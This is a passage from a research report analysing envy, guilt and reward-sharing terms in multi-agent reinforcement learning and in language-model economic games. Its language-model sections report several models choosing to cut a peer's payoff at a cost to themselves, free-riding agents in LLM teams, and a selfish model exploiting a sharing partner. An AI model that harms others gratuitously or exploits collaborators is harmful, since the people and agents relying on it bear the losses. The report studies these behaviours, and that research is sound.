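An appendix to the paper sets out a simple model of why fines can sustain cooperation. This report calls the model's rates *k*₁ and *k*₂ because the appendix uses α and β differently from the main text. Suppose defecting earns 1 more than cooperating in the short term, and a share *p* of the group cooperates. The average agent then earns 1 − *p* more than a cooperator. Envy takes *k*₁(1 − *p*) from each cooperator, and fines take *k*₂(1 − *p*) from each defector. Cooperating is the better choice only if (*k*₂ − *k*₁)(1 − *p*) is above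 1, so *k*₂ must exceed *k*₁ by more than 1. If the difference is 2, cooperating is better until half the group cooperates. Hughes and colleagues give a weaker condition, saying that an equilibrium with some cooperators appears when *k*₂ is larger than *k*₁.

Another assumption of the model is that the fines fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. Staying out of a punisher's way may itself amount to cooperating in Harvest, and fear of retaliation gives punishers reason to leave each other alone. But the reward formula directs the fines at whoever is ahead. In Harvest with equal agents, the agent ahead has usually just eaten a lot, so it is usually a defector. When some agents earn more per apple than others, as in Demir and colleagues' version of the game, the agent ahead may not be a defector.

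Envy did not improve cooperation in Cleanup, although the agents had the same beam. A fined agent in Harvest only has to stop what it is doing, whereas in Cleanup it has to leave the apples, go to the river and clean, and a fine for standing in the orchard does not make cleaning more attractive. According to the appendix, policing can emerge only if agents learn to defect first, which happens in Harvest but not in Cleanup. Guilt, by contrast, helped mainly in Cleanup.

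A later comparison suggests that agents can do better in both games than they do with envy and guilt. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) compares three kinds of trained agents under the same 1-to-50 fine: selfish agents, inequity-averse agents and agents with a new rule. The new rule gives others' reward a positive weight, favours equal outcomes, and uses expected future rewards instead of past ones. It produced higher collective reward and more equality than either alternative. Because the rule differs from inequity aversion in more than one way, the comparison does not show whether the gain came from dropping envy or from using expected future rewards.

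### Take apples: harm with nothing to deter

Unlike the envious agent's fines in Harvest, the harm an agent can do in Hughes and colleagues' Take apples game can't be defended as useful. Two agents are in separate rooms, and the left room starts with twice as many apples as the right. At any time, the agent on the right can press a button that removes all the uncollected apples from the left room, but it doesn't receive them. The episode ends when no apples are left to collect.

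Selfish agents have no reason to press the button, and the selfish learners in the experiment did not press it. The envious agents did, destroying the richer player's apples for no extrinsic benefit.

The formula predicts this for any level of envy (α) above 0, because pressing the button doesn't reduce the right agent's own reward. Suppose the left room holds 20 apples and the right room holds 10, and we apply the formula to the final totals. If the right agent never presses the button, its utility is 10 − 10α, which is −40 when α is 5. If it waits until the left agent has eaten 10 apples and then destroys the rest, both finish with 10 and its utility is 10.

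The left agent started with more, but it has not over-harvested or taken anything from the right agent, so there is no bad behaviour to punish or deter. The destruction is gratuitous harm in the sense used here, and it comes from the same reward term that produced sustainable harvesting in the other game.

### How envious are people?

Fehr and Schmidt's original estimates were rough. To match earlier bargaining experiments, they assumed that 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 145 estimates of α and 144 of β from 40 articles. The weighted averages are 0.467 for α (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and 0.331 for β (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396).

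The α of 5 used in training is more than ten times the human average and higher than the most envious type Fehr and Schmidt assumed. The β of 0.05 is less than a sixth of the human average. Both differences make the fining beam more attractive. In the two-player example, an agent with the average human values would fire only at a target leading by at least about 22 points, while an agent with the training values would fire at a lead of one apple. This gap widens when the penalty recurs on every step.

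Estimates of α vary widely. The unweighted median is only 0.12, and 57 of the 145 estimates are 0 or below, which means no aversion to being behind or even some pleasure in others doing better. Estimates are also higher in strategic games than in individual choices, possibly because people in strategic games respond to how the other player treated them, and this response looks like envy in a model that doesn't account for intentions.

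This kind of envy does not easily explain some human punishment. In the 16-city experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, players in groups of four paid 1 token to remove 3. For a lone punisher who is level with or behind everyone else, the threshold is 3(1 + α)/α, which is above 3 for every α, so no amount of envy would lead that player to punish alone. Two players punishing together would each need an α above 3 − β, far beyond the average. Yet people in these groups punished often. Envious agents in Harvest never face this constraint because the beam does so much damage relative to the reward its user loses.

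### Envy-like choices in language models

Several recent studies have looked for similar preferences in language models, which were not trained on the Fehr-Schmidt formula. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports values for Google's Gemma in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. The study estimates an α of about 0.454 and a β of about 0.542. It describes Gemma as less envious and more guilty than people, though this α is nearly the same as Nunnari and Pozzi's human average. The α is also hard to accept because Gemma took any positive offer, which implies an α of 0 in Fehr and Schmidt's model. A player with an α of 0.454 would reject anything below about 24% of the sum.

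In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight language models choose between payoffs for themselves and a peer. In one version of the game, the model could choose 5 points for itself and 7 for the peer, 4 and 2, 1 and −1, or −3 and −5. It chose once, again after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and a third time after seeing what the peer had supposedly picked. The 56 model pairings and 16 cue combinations produced 896 conversations for each of three sets of payoffs.

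A model that wanted the most points for itself, or the highest total, would take the first option. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 took the second every time, giving up 1 point and leaving the peer 5 points worse off. If this choice reflects a Fehr-Schmidt preference, α must be at least 0.5 above β. But Mistral Small reliably took the same option, and Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe that model as cooperative because it explained its choice in terms of fairness. A single choice like this can't distinguish envy from a preference for a modest, positive result for both.

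After an aggressive move by its peer, Qwen-3-30B switched from the first option to the third, giving up 4 points to cut the peer's score by 8. Ramamoorthy and colleagues cite this as envy, but aversion to being behind does not explain it, because the second option would have given Qwen the same lead and 3 more points. The choice reflected either a preference for the peer's loss beyond its effect on the gap, or a mistake. Llama 4 Maverick was the most consistently destructive of the eight models. When the payoffs let it widen the gap by hurting the peer more, it chose heavy losses for the peer even when this lowered its own payoff.

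These results depend heavily on the setting. The prompt presented the game as a 100-point evaluation and told the model whether it was leading or lagging, which is close to telling it that relative position matters. Choices in isolated tests may also be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared 15 standard preference tests with three social dilemmas and found that preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict what language models did in the dilemmas. Behavioural models fitted in one dilemma had some predictive value in the others.

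Retaliation in a repeated game is therefore more informative. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents play as two producers who each chose a quantity to produce. The price fell as the total quantity rose, and each producer's payoff was its own quantity × (15 − total quantity). The agents settled on 3.75 each, which gives the highest joint payoff. In round 6, the experimenters forced one producer up to 5.625, and the other responded by raising its own quantity to 5.

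Most of that response was profitable, since the best selfish reply to a quantity of 5.625 is about 4.69. Going further, to 5, lowered the agent's payoff by 0.1 and its rival's by about 1.8. Yao and colleagues account for this extra harm with a penalty on the difference between the two quantities, with a fitted weight of 1.0. This penalty compares actions, whereas the Fehr-Schmidt formula compares payoffs. Fitting that formula to the same move gives an α of 0.125, a small fraction of the 5 used in Harvest. Both numbers come from a single response, and some value could be found to match any response.

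The later rounds are harder to explain by envy. When the experimenters cut the rival's quantity to 2.5, the agent immediately returned to 3.75 and the fitted weight fell to 0. The weight was also 0 in the final round, when the agent played its best selfish reply and did no extra harm. An agent with a fixed aversion to being behind would still give up some of its own payoff to reduce a richer rival's in the last round. Stopping when there is no future behaviour left to influence looks more like deterrence, but the model may not have arrived at that strategy by itself, because the prompt in a companion game told it to punish a rival that exploited it.

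## Aversion to being ahead of others

The other penalty in the Fehr-Schmidt formula, set by β, applies only while an agent is ahead. In a two-player game, an agent that is ahead values each of its own points at 1 − β and each of the other agent's points at β. If β is 0.4, the agent values its next apple at 0.6. This penalty, or guilt, makes defection less rewarding as soon as it puts the defector ahead, even if no one punishes the defector.

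Guilt also makes an agent less willing to harm one that is already behind. If an action gives an agent *g* and takes *d* from an agent behind it, the first agent's subjective reward changes by (1 − β)*g* − β*d*. In Coins, a player who takes the other player's coin gains 1 and the other player loses 2, so the change is 1 − 3β. A player that is ahead therefore has no reason to take the coin once β is above 1/3. The average human β, 0.331, is just below that threshold. But a player with guilt and no envy gives no weight to the reward of anyone ahead of it. While it trails by three points or more, the coin is worth one point to it, as it is to a selfish player.

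These figures are based on a single payoff per decision. When rewards are smoothed, the guilt penalty recurs, as the envy penalty does. With γλ at 0.9, an agent that stays ahead of everyone loses about 9β in later penalties for each apple. A β of 0.05 cancels nearly half the apple's value, and a β above about 0.11 cancels all of it.

### When cooperation can sustain itself

In their appendix, Hughes and colleagues use a simple model of short-term payoffs to show how guilt could keep cooperation going. Suppose defecting earns *d*, cooperating earns a smaller amount *c*, and a share *p* of a large group cooperates. The average payoff is then *d* − (*d* − *c*)*p*, so a defector is ahead of it by (*d* − *c*)*p*. Guilt of strength *b* subtracts *b*(*d* − *c*)*p* from each defector's payoff. Cooperators are never ahead, so they lose nothing to guilt. Cooperating is therefore the better short-term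 choice when *bp* is above 1. If *b* is 2, more than half the group must be cooperating.

A defector's guilt therefore grows as cooperation spreads, whereas in the model of envy and fines the pressure on defectors fades. But guilt can't start cooperation, because when everyone defects, nobody is ahead and nobody is penalised. Hughes and colleagues argue that this is why guilt works in Cleanup, where several agents cooperate in the earliest behaviour the group learns, but not in Harvest. Cleanup begins with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so no agent earns anything until some of them clean it.

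Hughes and colleagues require only that *b* be above 0, but the argument works only if *b* is above 1, because *p* cannot exceed 1. Fehr and Schmidt rule out guilt that strong, and the β that worked best in training was 0.05. Because the penalty recurs, its total effect could still be large enough if smoothed rewards fade slowly. With γλ at 0.9, a β of 0.05 acts like a *b* of about 0.46, which is too weak. With γλ at 0.97, it acts like a *b* of about 1.3, which is enough once roughly four in five agents cooperate.

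### Guilt in Cleanup and Harvest

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned a much higher collective return than selfish groups, and two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Unlike the envious agents in Harvest, they didn't lose reward to fines. Hughes and colleagues explain the cleaning as the fastest way for an agent to reduce its guilt, because it creates apples for the others to eat. The simple model doesn't predict this division of labour, since it has no point at which the river is clean enough that another cleaner adds little.

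When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty, the benefit disappeared. This test is easier to interpret than the matching one for envy because the agent that receives the penalty is also the one whose behaviour has to change, and no second agent has to learn to aim a beam at it.

Wei and colleagues got weaker results in Cleanup with pairs of agents and a different learning algorithm. In a version where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both inequity-averse agents became regular cleaners in only two of ten runs. The inequity-averse pairs had more equal rewards than selfish pairs (0.60 against 0.34 on the equality measure) but cleaned about as much (17% of steps against 18%). The agent that did little cleaning mostly reduced the gap by leaving apples for the other one, which makes the outcome fairer without producing more apples. However, the inequity-averse agents had both penalties,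 so the result does not isolate the effect of guilt.

In Harvest, making all five agents guilty only slightly improved collective return, apples eaten and sustainability. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to a noisy signal. Which agent is ahead depends on the exact location of the apples, which changes quickly, so the penalty is a poor guide to whether an agent is harvesting sustainably.

A more basic problem is that guilt penalizes eating more than others, and a group can destroy its apples while everyone eats the same amount. Wei and colleagues' selfish pairs had an equality of 0.99 in Harvest but left hardly any apples by the end. The inequity-averse pairs did no better, collecting 0.43 points per step against 0.49 for the selfish pairs, although this comparison used a single random seed.

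### Give apples and Dictate apples

Hughes and colleagues also built two small games in which an agent can help another directly. As in Take apples, the two agents are in separate rooms. In Give apples, the left agent starts with twice as many apples as the right agent and can press a button that adds apples to the right room without taking any from the left. In Dictate apples, the left room starts with all the apples, and the button moves every uneaten apple to the right room.

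Selfish agents did not press either button. Guilty agents pressed both buttons significantly more often, even in Dictate apples, where pressing could only reduce their own extrinsic reward.

The formula explains the first result. If the final totals would be 20 and 10, the left agent's utility is 20 − 10β, and extra apples for the other agent raise that utility by narrowing the gap. Giving up its own apples requires a much higher β. If Dictate apples starts with 20 apples, each apple the left agent gives away while it is ahead lowers its own total by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so giving raises its utility only if β is above 1/2. Above that threshold, the agent would eat 10 apples and then press the button. Below it, the agent would eat all 20. As in Cleanup, an agent with a much lower β could still have reason to give because the penalty recurs.

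People's choices are less all-or-nothing than this. In laboratory versions of the game, most people offer between 10% and 50%. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that some of these choices suggest that guilt doesn't increase linearly with the size of the lead.

### Exploitation, and what punishers change

Selfish agents can easily exploit guilty ones. Once a selfish agent is ahead, its reward has no effect on a guilty agent's subjective reward, so the guilty agent has no reason to fine it for staying in the orchard while others clean. Hughes and colleagues found that guilt produced cooperation only when the whole group had it, whereas one envious agent was enough in Harvest.

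Fehr and Schmidt's analysis of common-project games shows that guilt can easily fail to sustain contributions. In a four-player game where each token contributed pays every player 0.4, the giver loses 0.6 per token, so a player will consider contributing only if their β is at least 0.6. One player below that level is enough to end all contributions, partly because of envy. Fehr and Schmidt assume that contributors dislike being behind the free rider at least as much as they dislike being ahead.

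Guilt without envy is slightly more robust. When one player free-rides, the other three can keep contributing if their β is above 0.9. Each free rider leaves a contributor with one fewer player to feel guilty about overtaking, so with two free riders the required β rises to 1.8, which is outside Fehr and Schmidt's range. Consistent with this, 73% of the 1,042 people in the experiments Fehr and Schmidt collected gave nothing in the final round when punishment was impossible.

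Fehr and Schmidt's model makes a different prediction when players can punish each other. A single player can then sustain full contributions from an otherwise selfish group, provided this player has enough guilt to contribute when others do and enough envy to make its threat of punishment credible. Guilt keeps the punisher from free-riding, while the others contribute to avoid being punished.

This suggests that guilty learning agents could survive in a mixed group if a few envious agents fined those who exploited them. However, envy did not improve cooperation in Cleanup, the game where guilt helps most. Fines would also disturb the guilt signal. In a group of five with β at 0.05, a 50-point fine takes 0.625 from the subjective reward of every guilty agent that was level with the target, and roughly nine times as much in total by the time the effect fades. These agents lose reward even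 though they neither fired the beam nor did anything wrong.

### Rejecting an offer that is too generous

A guilty agent can also narrow its lead by destroying its own reward, which may hurt the other agent too. In the ultimatum game, for example, if the proposer keeps 10 cents and offers 90, the responder can make the outcome equal by rejecting the offer, which leaves both with nothing.

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, accepting this offer gives a utility of 90 − 80β, so only a responder with a β above 1.125 would reject it. Because the model keeps β below 1, it predicts that people accept every offer that favours them. Keeping β below 1 does not ensure acceptance by learning agents with smoothed rewards. If γλ is 0.9 and no later rewards change the gap, an agent that accepted the 90 points would incur penalties of about 9β × 80, so a β above about 0.12 would be enough to make it reject the offer.

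Guilt can therefore cause harm. When the responder rejects 90 cents, the proposer loses 10 cents and the responder gains nothing, so the harm is gratuitous if the rejection deters nothing. The responder is not acting out of spite, because it treats the proposer's loss as a reason not to reject. It rejects because its guilt about being ahead outweighs the value of its own 90 cents.

*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn this behaviour from others. Two hundred people recruited online first accepted or rejected offers of 10 to 90 cents out of a dollar. They then made 100 decisions on behalf of another player, the "Teacher", and after each one learned what the Teacher would have preferred. For half of the participants, the Teacher usually rejected only offers that left the Teacher behind.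 For the other half, the Teacher also tended to reject offers that put the Teacher ahead. Finally, everyone responded to offers for themselves again.

At the start, people rejected favourable offers far less often than unfavourable ones. Between the first and last stages, rejections of the 90-cent offer rose by 15 percentage points more among people with the second Teacher than among those with the first, and rejections of the 70-cent offer rose by 10 points more. In a second experiment, participants received no feedback about the most extreme offers, but the difference for the 90-cent offer was still 12 points.

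These differences do not show that people learned to reject favourable offers, because neither experiment had a group without a Teacher. The first Teacher may instead have taught people to accept such offers. One reviewer points out that this explanation fits the second experiment better, because rejections of the 90-cent offer fell after the first Teacher and did not change significantly after the second. The journal, eLife, rated the evidence for the main claims "incomplete".

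Zhang and colleagues describe these rejections as enforcing a norm of equality, but the proposer who loses money has just offered the responder most of it. This resembles the punishment of generous players in the 16-city experiment. Participants also believed they faced a different proposer each time, so rejecting an offer could not bring them more equal offers from the same person later.

Children sometimes reject favourable allocations too. In *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, eight- and nine-year-olds rejected them only when a partner was present, but they rejected some unfavourable allocations even when alone.

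### Setting the strength of guilt from human data

Researchers usually choose the strength of a guilt penalty by trying several values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate it from people instead. They used an existing dataset in which 40 people in a brain scanner chose between a safe payoff and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. After a partner's bad outcome, happiness fell 1.118 points more when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. Although the paper calls its method "neurally grounded", this estimate uses none of the brain data.

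They then trained pairs of agents that took turns choosing, for both of them, between a safe payoff and a lottery. If the chooser took the lottery and its partner received less than the lottery's expected value, the chooser lost the shortfall multiplied by a guilt weight. This penalty depends on who made the choice and the size of the partner's shortfall, whereas the β penalty depends on who is ahead.

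The table gives the results over 1,000 test episodes, with payoffs divided by 30. The last column is the total guilt penalty divided by the weight, which cannot be calculated for selfish agents.

| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Pair's total return | Gap between the agents' returns | Partner's shortfall from lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 10% | 22.7 | 2.55 | – |
| 0.5 | 15% | 20.4 | 2.20 | 4.3 |
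| 1 | 40% | 20.1 | 1.78 | 3.1 |
| 1.118 (from human data) | 46% | 18.4 | 1.55 | 2.6 |

People chose the safe option 48% of the time, so the weight estimated from human data, 1.118, gave the closest match. The match is weak support for the method. The estimate has a standard error of 7.39, so it can't be distinguished from zero or from a weight several times larger. It is also measured in happiness points, while the penalty multiplies payoffs, so there is no reason to expect the same number to suit both. Because safe choices became more common as the weight rose, some weight was likely to match the human rate. Mehta and Shah also trained each version only once, so chance could explain the small difference between weights of 1 and 1.118.

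The partner's shortfall, the closest thing to a measure of harm, fell by about 40% as the weight rose from 0.5 to 1.118, but it counts only the lotteries that turned out badly for the partner. The pair's total return was lowest with the human-based weight. If that total includes the guilt penalties, they could account for up to 2.9 of the 4.3 points lost relative to selfish agents. The rest would be a real loss of payoff, and the partners the penalty was meant to protect may have borne some of it.

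## Reward mixing: giving agents a share of each other's reward

Envy and guilt depend on which agent is ahead. Reward mixing makes no such comparison. Each agent keeps a fraction *s* of its own extrinsic reward, and the rest goes to the other agents in equal parts. With *n* agents and extrinsic rewards *R*, the subjective reward of agent *i* is

*u*ᵢ = *s* · *R*ᵢ + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) · Σ *R*ⱼ

where the sum runs over the other agents. At *s* = 1 the agent is selfish. At *s* = 1/*n* every agent's reward counts equally, so all of them learn from the group's average, often called a team reward.

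The weight on others' reward, (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1), is never negative when *s* is at most 1, so an agent never gains from another's loss in itself. In Take apples, where the envious agent destroyed its richer neighbour's apples, an agent with mixed rewards would lose 1 − *s* for every apple it destroyed. But an agent often gains something else by harming others, and mixing removes the incentive only if the agent shares enough of its reward.

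### When harm still pays

Suppose a harmful action gives an agent *g*, takes *d* from its target, and gives the bystanders *b* in total. The agent's subjective reward changes by *sg* − (1 − *s*)(*d* − *b*)/(*n* − 1). If the target loses more than the bystanders gain, the action pays when

*s* > (*d* − *b*)/((*n* − 1)*g* + *d* − *b*)

Suppose one of five agents can remove a rival with a time-out beam, which lets it eat 4 extra apples while the rival misses 10. If nobody eats the other 6, the agent gains from firing only if it keeps more than 10/26, or about 0.38, of its own reward, so it will fire if it keeps half but not if it keeps 0.3. If the bystanders eat the other 6, the time-out moves 10 apples from the rival to the other agents without changing the total. The threshold then drops to 4/20, or 0.2, which is equal sharing, so any agent that keeps more than an equal share has reason to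 fire.

Under equal sharing, the change in subjective reward is (*g* + *b* − *d*)/*n*, so harm increases an agent's subjective reward exactly when it raises the group's total. This gives agents a reason to stop an over-harvester. If the over-harvester loses 10 apples during a time-out, but enough grow back for the others to eat 15 more, the total rises by 5. However, agents would have the same reason to remove an agent that had done nothing wrong, if the others could get more reward from its apples.

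That case is plausible. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained up to seven agents on Commons Harvest, a game much like HarvestPatch. Even with a team reward, seven agents collected less than a single agent alone. They point out that all seven would be better off if one harvested and the rest stayed in an empty corner. With a team reward and a long enough time-out beam, the best harvester would have reason to keep the other six out of play.

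Under reward mixing, using the fining beam benefits the punisher only if the fine changes later behaviour, and the more agents share, the larger the gain from that change must be. With equal sharing among five agents, the group must collect more than 51 extra apples. If each agent keeps half of its own reward and everyone benefits equally from the extra apples, 34 are enough, because the punisher gives less weight to the target's 50-point loss. The punisher then gains even though the group ends up 17 points worse off. A selfish agent needs only slightly more than 5 extra apples, since its fifth of them covers the point it loses by punishing.

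### An early test in stag hunts

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, tested reward mixing in games where the obstacle to cooperation is distrust rather than the temptation to defect. In a stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt or forage. In their version, both get 2 if both hunt, a forager gets 1 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts alone gets much less. Hunting together is best for both, but a selfish player will forage if it doubts that its partner will hunt.

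Mixing helps because an agent with a share in its partner's reward takes into account that foraging while the partner hunts leaves the partner to be gored. If hunting alone gives a reward of −6, a selfish player hunts only when it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is at least 7/8. For a player that weighs both rewards equally, the threshold is 7/16. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's share in the other's reward makes learning more likely to settle on hunting. A designer who controls only one agent, and cares only about that agent's own reward, may therefore still want to give it a share in its partner's reward.

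In experiments on this simple game, one sharing agent did almost as well as two. The effect was much weaker in larger groups. When five agents played the game in a fully connected network, a single agent had little influence on the outcome, although an agent at the centre of a star-shaped network had a lot. In a game where the lowest effort among five players determined everyone's payoff, they coordinated poorly even when all five shared rewards.

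Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against giving the partner's reward more weight than the agent's own. An agent with such weights may accept a loss larger than its partner's gain. If the partner's reward has equal or lower weight, the agent gives up some of its own reward only when the pair's total rises.

### How much sharing is enough

In social dilemmas, unlike in stag hunts, an agent can gain by defecting even when it is sure the others will cooperate. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much reward agents must share to remove that temptation. A game's self-interest level is the largest share *s* of its own reward that each agent can keep while still doing better by cooperating, whatever the others do. With *n* agents, it lies between 1/*n* and 1, and a high level means a little sharing is enough.

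In the common-project game from the 16-city experiment, for example, contributing a token lowers the giver's own reward by 0.6 and raises the other three players' combined reward by 1.2. The giver's subjective reward therefore changes by −0.6*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*), or 0.4 − *s*, so contributing increases it when players keep less than 0.4 of their own reward.

Willis and colleagues present this sharing as a contract that selfish agents would sign because it benefits them, whereas most training experiments impose it. Agents can also give each other rewards voluntarily during play. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved that a gift always lowers the giver's payoff in a single-round game, so agents stop giving once learning settles. However, gifts early in training made agents in a stag hunt game more likely to end up hunting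 together.

Games like Cleanup are too complex to solve analytically, so in 2025 Willis and colleagues estimated their self-interest levels by training agents. They used three games from Melting Pot, a public collection of multi-agent test games. They began training with one selfish agent and added others until the group was complete. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing, but groups of five or more ate everything. Willis and colleagues then lowered *s* in steps, training the same agents for another 9,000 episodes at each step, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. The estimate is the largest *s* at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total found. This is a demanding test because the agents start out selfish and have to unlearn defection.

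| Game | Agents | Estimated self-interest level | Total reward at *s* = 0.33 | At 0.29 | At 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 295 | 540 | 510 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None (sharing did not help) | – | – | – |

The difference between Commons Harvest and Clean Up is uncertain. Willis and colleagues counted a total as worse if the *p*-value was below 0.1, and the *p*-value for Clean Up at 0.29 was 0.06. With the usual cutoff of 0.05, both games would have the same estimate.

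Reward sharing changed who cleaned the river in Clean Up. Before sharing, three agents cleaned at the start of an episode, left as soon as apples appeared and returned only when the apples stopped growing. Afterwards, one of them cleaned full-time and ate no apples, getting its reward from its share of what the others earned by eating them.

Agents in a group at its self-interest level can still have reason to harm each other. At *s* = 0.29 with seven agents, each agent values its own reward 2.5 times as much as any other agent's. If no bystanders are affected, an agent therefore has reason to harm another whenever it gains more than 40% of what its target loses. An agent that gains 4 apples by making a rival lose 10 is right at the limit, and one that gains 5 has reason to do it. The self-interest level measures whether agents choose the cooperative policies found in training over the selfish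 ones, and those policies may not include every way to do harm.

In Externality Mushrooms, agents choose among four kinds of mushroom. A red one gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 points divided among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 points divided among everyone except the eater. An orange one destroys red mushrooms, which is meant as punishment. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's total reward. Willis and colleagues found that the game is not a social dilemma, because eating any mushroom makes more of the same kind grow. A selfish agent that eats green mushrooms benefits later, when the others eat the new ones.

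Selfish agents placed directly in the full group didn't learn this and ate almost only red mushrooms. Those that started alone and gained companions one at a time learned to eat green ones. The hard part was learning about a distant consequence, and changing whose reward counts doesn't make that easier.

### Lazy agents and noisy rewards

Sharing reward can also make learning harder. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a single team reward. When one learning algorithm controlled both agents, it often produced one active agent and one "lazy" one. They compare this to a football team rewarded for goals. If one player has become the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves.

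When the agents learned separately, the problem was spurious reward. An agent is rewarded for things its teammate did out of sight, and it can't tell which of its own actions, if any, helped. In larger groups, an agent's own actions explain less of the reward. Sunehag and colleagues kept the team reward but trained a network to split its expected value into a part for each agent, based on what that agent observed. This worked much better than either of the other approaches.

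A lazy agent under a team reward gains nothing from its idleness that its teammates do not also gain, so it is not necessarily a free rider in the usual sense of an agent that does better by leaving the work to others. It may also look peaceful simply because it does very little.

Partial sharing is a compromise between good incentives and a clear signal. When Willis and colleagues trained new groups without gradually reducing *s*, the groups did best at the self-interest level rather than with a full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that when an agent keeps more of its own reward, it can more easily learn which of its actions earned it.

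The problem also occurs in teams of language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as a persistent problem in both older multi-agent learning and language model training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists five recurring failures, including free-riding, in which one model contributes almost nothing but receives equal credit. One remedy it cites, SHARP, rewards each model according to how much its presence adds to the team's result.

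### Adding a preference for equality

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Cleanup on a team reward. In all ten runs, one agent did practically all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples, giving an equality score of 0.06. These pairs earned 0.18 points per step, more than selfish pairs (0.12) but far less than pairs trained on Wei and colleagues' own rule (0.31). Cleaning took up about as much time under both rules, 28% and 30% of steps, so two part-time cleaners were much more effective than one specialist.

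For two agents with positive returns, their rule is

*u* = (*a* · *R*ₒwₙ^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) · *R*ₒₜₕₑᵣ^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where *a* is the weight on the agent's own return and *ρ* controls fairness. When *ρ* is 1, this is ordinary reward mixing. (The paper gives the value as 0, but that does not match the formula.) As *ρ* falls, the lower of the two returns counts for more.

Unlike the Fehr-Schmidt formula, this one favours equality without making another agent's loss attractive, because the weight on the other agent's return shrinks when that agent is ahead but stays positive. Wei and colleagues used *a* = 0.3 and *ρ* = 0.2 in Cleanup. With these settings, an agent that has a return of 5 while the other has 20 values an extra point for itself at about 0.67 and an extra point for the other at 0.52. If the returns are reversed, the weights are 0.14 and 1.01.

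The pair cleaned more when the rule put more weight on the other agent's return, and they divided the cleaning and the apples more evenly when the preference for fairness was stronger. But equality collapsed again when the agents gave their own return very little weight. In Harvest, the rule produced 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.58 for a team reward, again with a single random seed.

Agents under the new rule tended not to punish free riders, which Wei and colleagues list as a limitation. This is unsurprising given the formula, because when both returns are equal, a 50-point fine lowers the punisher's own utility by roughly 35 points, and only a large later improvement could make up for that. The paper appeared online in July 2026 but uses the template of a 2022 conference, and it compares the rule only with methods from 2018 or earlier.

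### Partners that do not share

Agents that share are easy to exploit. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using copies of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model. In each round of their game, two players divide ten coins. One player values each coin at 10 and the other at 1, but neither knows at first which role it has. The players exchange a message and then propose how many coins to take. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to them. The roles vary from round to round, so both players do best over time if they always give the coins to whoever values them more.

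| Pairing | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Two models trained on their own reward | 27.5 each |
| Two models trained on the summed reward | 49.9 each |
| One of each | 17.5 for the summed-reward model, 50.6 for the selfish one |

The selfish models usually told the truth about their role but then claimed every coin. A summed-reward model paired with a selfish one earned less than it would have by being selfish too, but the pair earned 68.1 in total, compared with 55 for two selfish models. Giving the coins to a partner that values them at 10 raises the sum even if the partner never reciprocates, so the exploited model was doing what its training had rewarded. The selfish model earned slightly more from exploitation than it could have from mutual cooperation, so it had no incentive to cooperate.

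Piche and colleagues did better with Advantage Alignment, a method that does not share rewards. It trains an agent to help its partner when the agent has recently done well and to work against the partner when the agent has done badly. These agents earned 26.2 against selfish partners, which earned 30.0, so they lost little to exploitation. When paired with each other, they earned 41.6, less than the summed-reward models did.

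Altruistic agents can also fail to cooperate because they do not trust each other. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2021; revised September 2026) analyses a one-shot, two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player adds a fixed, non-negative multiple of the other's payoff to their own. In one example, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −2.

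A player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 and lowers the other's payoff by 3, so a weight above 1/3 on the other's payoff is enough to prevent it. A player who defects against a defector gains 2 and lowers the other's payoff by 2, so preventing that takes a weight above 1. A player with a weight of 1/2 will therefore cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. This player values a defector's payoff just as much as a cooperator's and treats them differently only because defecting against a defector gains more and does less harm, although from outside it looks like retribution.

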